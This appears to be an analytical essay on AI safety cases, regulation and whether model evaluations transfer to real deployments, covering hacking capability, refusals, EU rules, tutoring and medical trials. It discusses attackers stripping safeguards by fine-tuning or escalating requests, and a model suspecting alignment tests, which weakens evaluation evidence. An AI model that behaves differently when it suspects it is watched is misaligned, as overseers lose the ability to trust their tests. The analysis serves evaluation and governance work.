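The results also depend heavily on the choice of proxy task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One set of 41 tasks measured how far a model could get in attacking software. The most severe outcome was arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved this, while the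 most capable proprietary models, tested without their safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average. Zero successes in 41 tasks puts the 95% upper bound on K3's success rate at about 7%.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, where success also means arbitrary code execution. The two tests used different tasks, and Moonshot's included a short hint. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 41 failures that K3 could not write such exploits. That conclusion would have been further off by October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, which is the training that follows initial training on a huge collection of text. Few criminals could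 pay for post-training on that scale, but other companies and governments could, and an inability argument for a published model has to hold against them too.

According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that these arguments would eventually fail as models crossed the thresholds on which the arguments rested. An inability argument is already hard to make for hacking, even for a model that anyone can download. One such model, Kimi K3, was particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

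Greater capability undermines the argument in other ways. A highly autonomous system could obtain tools that nobody meant to give it, so a developer could no longer argue that it is harmless because it has no access to tools. Dangerous abilities also overlap with those that customers pay for. For example, a model that can find and repair a subtle bug in an operating system already has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

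If a model is able to do something harmful, its developer has to argue that nobody will get it to do so. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates arguments that a system is incapable from arguments that it is capable but restricted. It classes trained refusal as an argument for incapability, along with the claim that a system could not cause serious harm however people modified it. That seems to be a mistake, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and fine-tuning may be enough to make it comply. Refusal belongs with the restrictions, which have to hold up wherever somebody might try to get around them.

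### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can try to make a model unable to do something dangerous by removing hazardous material from its training data. If this works, the model lacks the ability in every context, including on computers the developer will never see, because a prompt cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. This makes the method attractive for open-weight models, which, as Constantin notes, cannot be recalled once downloaded.

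Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case with published figures for the same model trained with and without security material. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

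Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to execute arbitrary code on a target with its protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
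| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker often needs only one flaw that works. If the failures were independent, an attacker with two flaws to choose from would succeed with at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the removal.

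The effect is probably small because the model can assemble the skill from other things it has learned. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating the control of capabilities as a goal separate from alignment, lists two related open problems: much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. Exploits, for example, are built from ordinary programming knowledge, such as how a program manages memory. Removal should work better where the danger lies in specific facts that are hard to derive from anything else, such as an unpublished laboratory protocol.

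People can also put the material back. A firm with the weights can fine-tune the model on security data, and a user can paste a manual on exploits into the prompt. K3.1 Pro accepts prompts of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough for several manuals.

The removal hurts defenders, because a company checking its old software for flaws needs the same skill as an attacker. Moonshot argues that open access helps such defenders. It justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, had scored 85.7% on the same test.

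This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, so it can hold even if the model has dangerous capabilities. The comparison with DeepSeek's model supports it, because an attacker could already download that model, which is slightly better. The comparison with proprietary models is weaker, because their developers can watch for attacks and close accounts. If each developer compares its release only with previous ones, the skill available to everyone can also keep rising without any single release adding much.

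A developer can also delay release. The Chinese company Z.ai deliberately rewarded its model GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws. The model also became highly capable of discovering exploits, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Such a delay is useful only if defenders use the time to repair software.

### Refusals and safeguards

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to behave well in general, for instance by being honest about what they have done. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. The training is most useful where nobody is trying to defeat it. A family asking for medical advice or an accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to fine-tune the model to be less careful. Tests in real settings are needed to show whether good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar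 situations.

Safety training is much weaker against a determined user. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul describes a grey zone of requests where the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist, for example, might ask the same question about a virus's surface proteins. Safety training teaches the model to respond according to how legitimate the request seems, but the user supplies the evidence of legitimacy and may be lying. An attacker can invent a respectable job, or start with innocent questions and escalate over several messages.

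If a model's weights are open, an attacker does not need to invent a story to get past its safeguards. Users can quickly remove them and run the model on machines with no internet connection, as Forkast points out about Kimi K3.

A developer who keeps the weights private can add safeguards around the model. Filters check inputs and outputs, usage rules forbid certain applications, and staff can suspend customers who break the rules. Under one such rule, OpenAI refused to support using GPT-3 to decide who is eligible for a job. These safeguards cover every product that uses the model through the developer's service, whatever its purpose, and the developer can improve them after release without retraining the model.

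The service can also use information that the model does not have. An analyst who suspects an account can look at hundreds of its requests together, while the model may have to judge from a single request. A developer can also ask customers to prove who they are and give vetted ones more freedom, a kind of access control that Wybitul proposes. A developer might want this control for a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive security work that refuses fewer requests.

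However, a user refused by a closed model can turn to an open one. According to The Decoder, the UK institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that holds, safeguards on a closed service can keep a new ability from determined attackers for about half a year, until an open model has it too. That delay is still valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws in their products.

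### What EU law asks of developers

The general-purpose chapter of the AI Act requires some of this work. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the November 2023 draft.

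Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division of duties by what each party controls and can foresee. The developer controls the design and training data and can foresee generic dangers, such as people using a language model to write malware. The deployer controls who uses the system, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the results. On this view, the law relaxes some duties for open-weight developers because they give up control over later use. That makes sense for duties that continue after release. But before release, an open-weight developer has as much control as any other and cannot recall the model afterwards, so it is sensible that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk.

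The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer who does not sign must show compliance in some other way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
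- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories to the Code must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. For each risk, they work out scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The measures must be robust enough against attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning.

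Hacker and colleagues had objected to a duty to analyse every possible high-risk use, and the final rules mostly avoid it. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread at scale, so the developer has to foresee large effects rather than every use that might cause them. Uses still matter when the developer designs the tests. Under the Code, testers should give the model the kinds of tools and surrounding software it will probably have in practice, and try as hard to bring out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. The developer therefore has to know that customers will connect the model to a web browser and a programming environment, but does not have to identify every workplace where this will happen.

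In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, whose maker could not specify every use in advance either. They think some foresight is still feasible, because developers can observe a broad range of uses and may even be able to forecast some with AI. They recommend management-based regulation, which requires developers and users to run a process for finding and managing risks but leaves many of the specifics to them.

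Most everyday harms fall outside the Code's list. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly at one employer, the high-risk rules for the recruitment system and the employer's own duties will usually apply. The model's developer may still have complied with every part of the safety chapter.

### Regulating the developer as an organisation

A legislator could also aim the rules at the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that rules for the most advanced AI apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development (for example, $1 billion). The rules would cover how the company trains, tests, secures and uses its models.

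They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it reasoned at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. If a rule applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers could avoid it by not looking for those properties. OpenAI had warned of a similar incentive in the French draft of the AI Act. A company's spending is easier to measure and does not depend on what its tests reveal.

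Some dangers also cannot be found in any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. Thieves might steal the company's methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. Rules for deployers would not cover these dangers. They would also be a poor defence against a model that deceives people, since its users may be the victims and may be unable to detect the deception.

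These are good reasons to regulate large developers, and they apply to a company that serves its models from its own computers. But the approach does little about a small firm that modifies an open-weight model, or about anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not present it as the only form of regulation and accept that the law may need rules for some uses. They also doubt that it is useful to describe safety as a property of a model, since safety often depends on the systems and processes around the model.

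### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, made the best-known case for that doubt in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument goes as follows:

1. A language model can write a persuasive phishing email for a particular person from public information. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed this in small tests of their own.
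2. The text of such an email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline for a project and ask the recipient to click on a link.
3. The harmful part is the web page or the attachment, and the criminal has no need to show it to the model.
4. The model therefore cannot distinguish the request from one by an honest colleague or a marketing department.
5. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to refuse to write emails.

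They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses check the link itself, so they work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Better safety training would not solve the problem, because the criminal in this example never has to bypass it.

They extend the argument to other kinds of misuse. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model asked for an essay on the French Revolution has no information about whether the essay is homework. On biological weapons, they argue that most of a terrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

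Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is wrong to produce however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They want developers to train models to refuse to produce it, and they put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They limit their claim mainly to misuse. They think it holds less strongly for bias and accidents, and they agree that it makes sense to study the model when the concern is wrong legal or medical advice.

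They had listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented, so it can avoid such images only by refusing all sexual images. They added that many developers accept this trade-off and that it is worthwhile, because users lose far less from a ban on nudes than from a ban on emails. The correction weakens their general thesis, because it means that a developer can sometimes prevent misuse at the model even when the model cannot recognise it.

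Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 May 2024 in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, that AI safety is *sometimes* a model property. He meant that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting, and that choosing where takes careful judgment. He agreed with many of their points but objected to blanket statements that rule out either option.

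The disagreement is partly about the word "property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether we can tell that a model is safe by examining it alone, which is clearly impossible for phishing. O'Keefe asks where an intervention does the most good. He is right on that practical question, and the example of sexual images supports him. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, for much ordinary misuse, interventions outside the model will be the most useful.

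The phishing argument also applies less widely than it did in 2024, because models now do more than write text. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves described a future system that would gather information from social media, write the email, take over the account, copy the data and hide the traces. When one agent does all of this, its task is recognizably criminal, so training it to refuse could help. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several sessions or models so that each handles only a piece that looks harmless. That takes more skill and effort, and a developer who monitors whole accounts may be able to connect some of the pieces.

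### Which risks to handle at the model

Three questions help to decide whether a developer should deal with a kind of misuse at the model: whether the output is harmful whatever the context, whether the model can see what makes it harmful, and what refusals cost legitimate users. A simple calculation connects them. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model can see. Let *H* be the harm that a refusal would prevent if the request is harmful, and *B* the benefit that it would destroy if the request is legitimate. Refusing is worthwhile if

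*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *B*

If the output is harmful in every context, *p* is 1 and the model should always refuse. Otherwise *p* depends on the information the model has. It is high when a user says they plan to rob somebody, and close to zero when a criminal asks for a polite email about a deadline. *H* counts only the harm that refusing prevents, so it is small if the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

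Suppose one email request in 10,000 comes from a criminal and the model cannot tell which. Refusing them all would make sense only if preventing one phishing email were worth losing 9,999 legitimate ones. This is implausible, especially since the criminal could write the email by hand. If one in 10,000 requests for help with making a virus more contagious came from a terrorist, the same calculation could easily favour refusal, because the harm might include a pandemic. The biological example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is therefore weaker than the phishing one. A developer can refuse to help with a few dangerous procedures while still helping with the rest of biology, and does not need to be certain that the model will never help a terrorist.

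| Output | Harmful whatever the context? | Can the model see what makes it harmful? | Cost of refusing | Where to act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Yes | None | Training data and refusals |
| Sexual images of adults | No, it depends on consent | Usually not | Low | Refusal of all such images |
| Exploit for a software flaw | No, defenders need them too | Sometimes | High for defenders | Access for vetted users, faster repairs |
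| Text of a phishing email | No | Rarely | Very high | Email scanners and blocked links |
| School essay | No | Rarely | High | The school |

Even in the first row, a developer has trouble confirming success, because the law restricts who may possess or produce such images, even to audit training data or test a model. Exploits are the hardest case for an open-weight developer. A company that runs its own service can offer them to vetted security teams, whereas Moonshot could only choose how much skill at writing exploits to leave in the weights.

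The calculation does not apply to mistakes. Nobody wants a wrong answer about a drug dose, and refusing every medical question would deprive many people of good answers. A developer can make the model more accurate for everyone at once. The harm from the remaining errors depends on whether a nurse checks the dose before giving the drug, which assessors have to find out in the hospital.

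## Checking whether model-level results hold in a given context

A developer's tests can replace separate assessments of each deployment context only if a model that does well in the tests also does well in use, for example in a hospital or a classroom. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could learn how well a model resists misuse by examining the model alone. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) extend this doubt to ordinary performance tests in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*.

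An evaluation of an older tool that does one job, such as scoring loan applicants, is targeted, because the developer trained the tool to predict one outcome and the evaluator can measure how often it does so correctly. The evaluation is also well scoped, because the tool will receive only loan applications. And it is reproducible, because a second evaluator using the same applications and the same metric will get the same result.

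Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model lacks all three properties. Its initial training teaches it to predict missing or upcoming words, which is not the task customers want it to do. Evaluators therefore test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that the scores predict performance on real tasks, a relationship Wang and colleagues call "often quite tenuous". The model's possible inputs also have no natural limit. Because prompts and fine-tuning change the model's behaviour, two evaluators can get different results on what seems to be the same task.

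Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A program that writes children's stories and one that screens mortgage applicants may share nothing except the model, so a rule that covers both can refer only to features of the model, such as its size. They would instead regulate uses and consequences, and keep model-level rules for severe and plausible risks that come from the technology itself, where other rules are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harms. A possible example is the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons.

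The contrast with older tools is slightly overstated. Selbst warned in earlier work on fairness that evaluators of single-task systems ignore the people and institutions around those systems. An evaluator can also recover much of what is missing by choosing one use. Once a clinic decides that a model will sort patients' messages by urgency, the evaluator knows what to measure and roughly what the inputs will look like. The evaluator must then determine how much the developer's results reveal about the model's performance in that clinic.

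Researchers seldom measure this. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. They found technical measures, such as success rates, in 83% of the papers and measures of how people work with the agent in 30%. Only 15% had both, and 5% followed results over time. (Their separate figures for academic and industry papers are both higher than the overall ones, so the percentages are probably rough.)

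### What happened when schools used AI tutors

Education has some of the best evidence, because several groups have run large randomised trials of AI tutors. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks guiding questions, in half of their lessons. They wrote starter questions, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Students in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the cohort to the 60th percentile.

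The gains were much smaller in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools there for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy during remedial sessions and could open an AI tutor called Khanmigo whenever they wanted help. The students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI, based on other research.

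*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial across 30 instructors at a US university, in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit almost as large. In that trial, instructors designed AI aids for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions or role-plays with simulated clients, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which a term later.

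| Setting | Who decided how students used the AI | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | The teacher, after a day's training | Mathematics test by an outside firm | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Mostly the student, within fixed sessions | District benchmark test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| One US university | A central design, according to Li and colleagues | Final grades | −0.37 SD |
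| 19 universities | The instructor | Supervised exams without AI | +0.32 SD |

A test of whether the underlying models can explain a fraction or a regression would hardly have predicted this pattern. The records from Tennessee suggest that one reason is that most students rarely asked for explanations, however good those were. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the students' messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In Sierra Leone, the teachers had made talking to the tutor part of the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than Google had requested.

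Li and colleagues attribute their success to instructors, who know their students better than a central designer does. The result from Sierra Leone fits this explanation, but the trial had no group of classes with a centrally designed tool, and it was too small to show which of the aids worked. The Sierra Leone and Tennessee results are also hard to compare. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee. Many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo used other mathematics software, which makes any tutor look less useful by comparison.

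Results can differ even within one classroom. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations (SD) larger for each additional SD of a student's prior mathematical skill. If the relationship is linear, a student one SD below average would have gained about 0.06 SD, and a student 1.3 SD below average would have gained nothing. A school that serves mostly struggling students should therefore not expect the average benefit.

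The choice of measure also affects whether a tool appears to help. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Students whose version was limited to tutoring did not do worse on the exams. An assessor who looked only at the practice problems would have missed the harm from unrestricted access.

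### Medical knowledge and the people who ask for it

Medical studies show more precisely where good model-level results fail to carry over, because researchers have tested the same models with and without users. Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public had to identify the condition in a written medical scenario. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people did no better than a control group who looked for answers in their usual way.

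For a user to end up with the right condition, the user has to supply enough information, the model has to recognise the condition, and the user has to pick it out of the answer. Roughly,

P(success) = P(enough information) × P(model is right, given the information) × P(user accepts the right answer)

If the middle term is 0.949 and the product is 0.345, the other two terms multiply to about 0.36. If a perfect model raised the middle term to 1 and users behaved as before, success would rise only from 34.5% to 36.4%. This estimate is rough because some people would have guessed the condition without help, and a better model can also improve the first term by asking good questions.

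Newer models do not reliably ask these questions. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent vague opening messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one case, a patient writes about throwing up, perhaps from food poisoning, and later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose, which suggests a life-threatening complication. All three models first gave home-care advice, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. In 9 of 12 conversations across four such cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

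The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask about urgent signs first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to suitable care and write a summary for a clinician. Premature advice fell from 9 conversations to none, and summaries appeared in 10 of 12 conversations, up from none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply.

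Hua and colleagues ran each of four cases only once, so they could not estimate how often such errors occur, and they used scripted patients rather than real users. But they showed that a few lines of instructions, which a deployer can write, change how a consultation begins. A test of the bare model may therefore overstate or understate how well a product built on it performs.

Switching from tidy cases to conversations can lower or raise a model's score. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and AI models questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of them correctly and the models 27%, and the physicians needed fewer questions. In other versions of the test, much of the models' accuracy had come from the answer options. But in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models did better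 on patient-style questions about how urgently someone needs care than on exam-style versions of the same questions, with 70.1% correct against 63.6%. An assessor therefore can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a standard amount.

Users with medical training sometimes benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Students with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were.

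In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, training was not enough for them to gain much from a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with access to the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have trusted their own judgment too much, or used the model only to look things up, whereas medical students facing unfamiliar diseases had more reason to accept its suggestions. If that is the explanation, a result found with students may not carry over to the doctors who will later supervise them.

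### Filters that do not know the rules of finance

The safeguards around a model can have the same problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg listed content risks specific to finance. They then ran open-source filters on examples that testers had collected by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the filters missed most of the listed risks.

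General filters look for things like hate speech and instructions for violence, so they can miss harms specific to a field such as finance. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer to put her savings into one company's shares. A general filter wouldn't flag this polite message, but the bank may have broken the rules on investment advice. So even if the developer's tests accurately show a low rate of harmful outputs, the bank can learn little from them about its legal risk.

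The study shows that "safe" meant something different in the test than in the bank, not that the filters failed at what their makers built them to do. More trials with the same filter would not remove that difference. Someone who knows the rules has to write examples of forbidden advice and similar answers that are permitted, then measure how well the filter separates the two.

### Teams of agents

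Many developers test one copy of a model at a time, but a customer may have several copies work together as agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have also observed in human groups. Agents in a team checked for problems less often, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

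Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team, but a group chat and mutual criticism did not. The remedy therefore depended on how the customer organised the agents, which a test of a single agent does not examine. A consultancy that wants to rely on such a test should at least run the same tasks with its own team structure and count how often a problem reaches the client.

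### When the model suspects a test

A test result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

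The model might have behaved just as well without suspecting a test, but the suspicion greatly reduces how much an assessor can learn from its good behaviour. Suppose the model behaves well in all of 1,000 scenarios, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and for those the upper bound is about 7%. Even these 40 runs may mislead, because the scenarios that looked least like a test may also have offered the least temptation to misbehave.

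An assessor can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. This involves presenting the same tempting situation in more and less realistic forms and checking whether misbehaviour rises as suspicion falls. If it does, the assessor can't trust the average score. If it doesn't, the result is encouraging, provided that suspicion actually fell and the model didn't just stop mentioning it.

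### When results do carry over

Some results do hold in new situations. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned lessons, held text conversations and wrote practice problems, with two prompts and little other guidance. Students learned about as much from them as from human tutors. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), access to an AI tutor raised the test scores of 334 university students by 0.23 standard deviations. These students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good scores, so they had a reason to use the tutor.

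Together with the results from Tennessee, these experiments suggest that skill at tutoring carries over fairly well to students who take part, but that participation varies with the setting. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to build participation into the exercises. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the AI tutor was part of a practice routine that required three correct answers in a row, although the gains were marginally significant. A school that wants to repeat a good result should therefore copy the routine as well as the software.

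Good behaviour can carry over too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to almost zero, although giving advice is a different task from resisting temptation oneself. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases much like those in the test, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not.

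Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote less optimistically in his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalises much better than other training, since Lindsey was describing what often happens.

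An assessor has reason to ask what the developer trained the model on, because two models with the same excellent score can deserve very different amounts of trust if only one was trained on cases similar to those in the test. A developer can make its score more informative by keeping some tests out of training entirely and by reporting results on situations that differ from the training data in several ways.

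A more ambitious approach tries to predict results on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a question demands of various kinds of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. They used them to rate questions from 63 tasks and compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models. If *d* is a question's demand on one scale and *a* the model's ability on it, the basic idea is that

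P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

where *k* determines how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The chance is one half when the demand equals the ability. With all the scales together, one can predict success on a question that the model has never faced. These predictions were better than those of other statistical methods, particularly on new tasks and benchmarks.

This is the best reason to think an assessor could learn about many contexts from a limited number of tests. The clinic would rate the demands of its patients' messages instead of testing the model on thousands of them. But it has to rate messages as patients actually write them. Answering a complete description of diabetes with a missed insulin dose requires medical knowledge, while answering a message about food poisoning also requires the model to ask for the missing fact. The scales also don't predict whether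 a frightened patient will read the answer to the end.

### Testing one inference

An assessor who wants to rely on a developer's result can start by writing down what they infer from it. Suppose a clinic wants an AI chatbot to tell patients who write in the evening whether to seek care at once, the next day or not at all. The supplier reports that the model chose the right level of urgency in 95% of written cases. The clinic infers that the model will be right about as often for its own patients. Writing this down leads the assessor to ask how those patients differ from the written cases.

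The next step is to list the differences, including those that have nothing to do with the model:

| | Supplier's test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Complete case in medical language | A few words, often misspelt |
| Form of the answer | One of several options | A conversation on a phone |
| Instructions | None | The clinic's own |
| Who acts on the answer | Nobody | The patient, often alone |
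| Version | The one the supplier tested | Whichever one the supplier now provides |

The clinic can't test everything, so it should start with the difference that is most likely to change the result and would do the most harm if it did. That is probably the first message, since problems arose in the exchange with the patient in both the trial by Bean and colleagues and the experiment with vague openings. A full field study would also cover this difference, but it would cost far more, and a bad result would not show which difference caused it.

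A paired test isolates the effect of how a case is presented. The clinic takes 200 past cases in which doctors later established how urgent the problem was. It gives the model each case twice, once as a complete summary and once as the patient's original message, with a simulated patient to answer any questions. The instructions and the model version stay the same. Before looking at the results, the clinic decides that if accuracy is more than five percentage points lower with the patients' messages, it will conclude that the model-level result does not hold in this context.

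Suppose the model gets 190 summaries right but only 160 of the original messages. In 36 cases (*b*) it is right only with the summary, and in 6 cases (*c*) only with the message. With *n* = 200 cases, the drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 15 points. Its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(42 − 4.5) / 200 ≈ 0.031

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 9 to 21 points, so the inference fails by the clinic's own standard. The clinic should first read the 36 cases. If the model mostly gave advice before asking about medication, an instruction to ask first might fix the problem. Advice that sent patients to hospital needlessly would need a different fix from advice that wrongly told them to wait.

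After changing the instructions, the clinic needs new cases, because it has adapted the chatbot to the old ones. If the drop disappears, the next test should involve people, who, unlike simulated patients, may skip questions or close the app halfway through. The clinic could ask volunteers to play patients with known conditions, and record both what the chatbot recommends and what the volunteers decide to do. Fifty volunteers would be enough to notice if many of them stop reading, but far too few to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. Until that test succeeds, a nurse can check the conversations before patients act on them.

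The result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Google updated Gemini in the middle of the trial in Sierra Leone and let the classes use the new version, as any other class would have done. The clinic's supplier may also update its model, so the clinic should save its test cases and repeat the paired test after each update. It should not share the cases with the supplier, who could train on them and raise the score without improving the advice.

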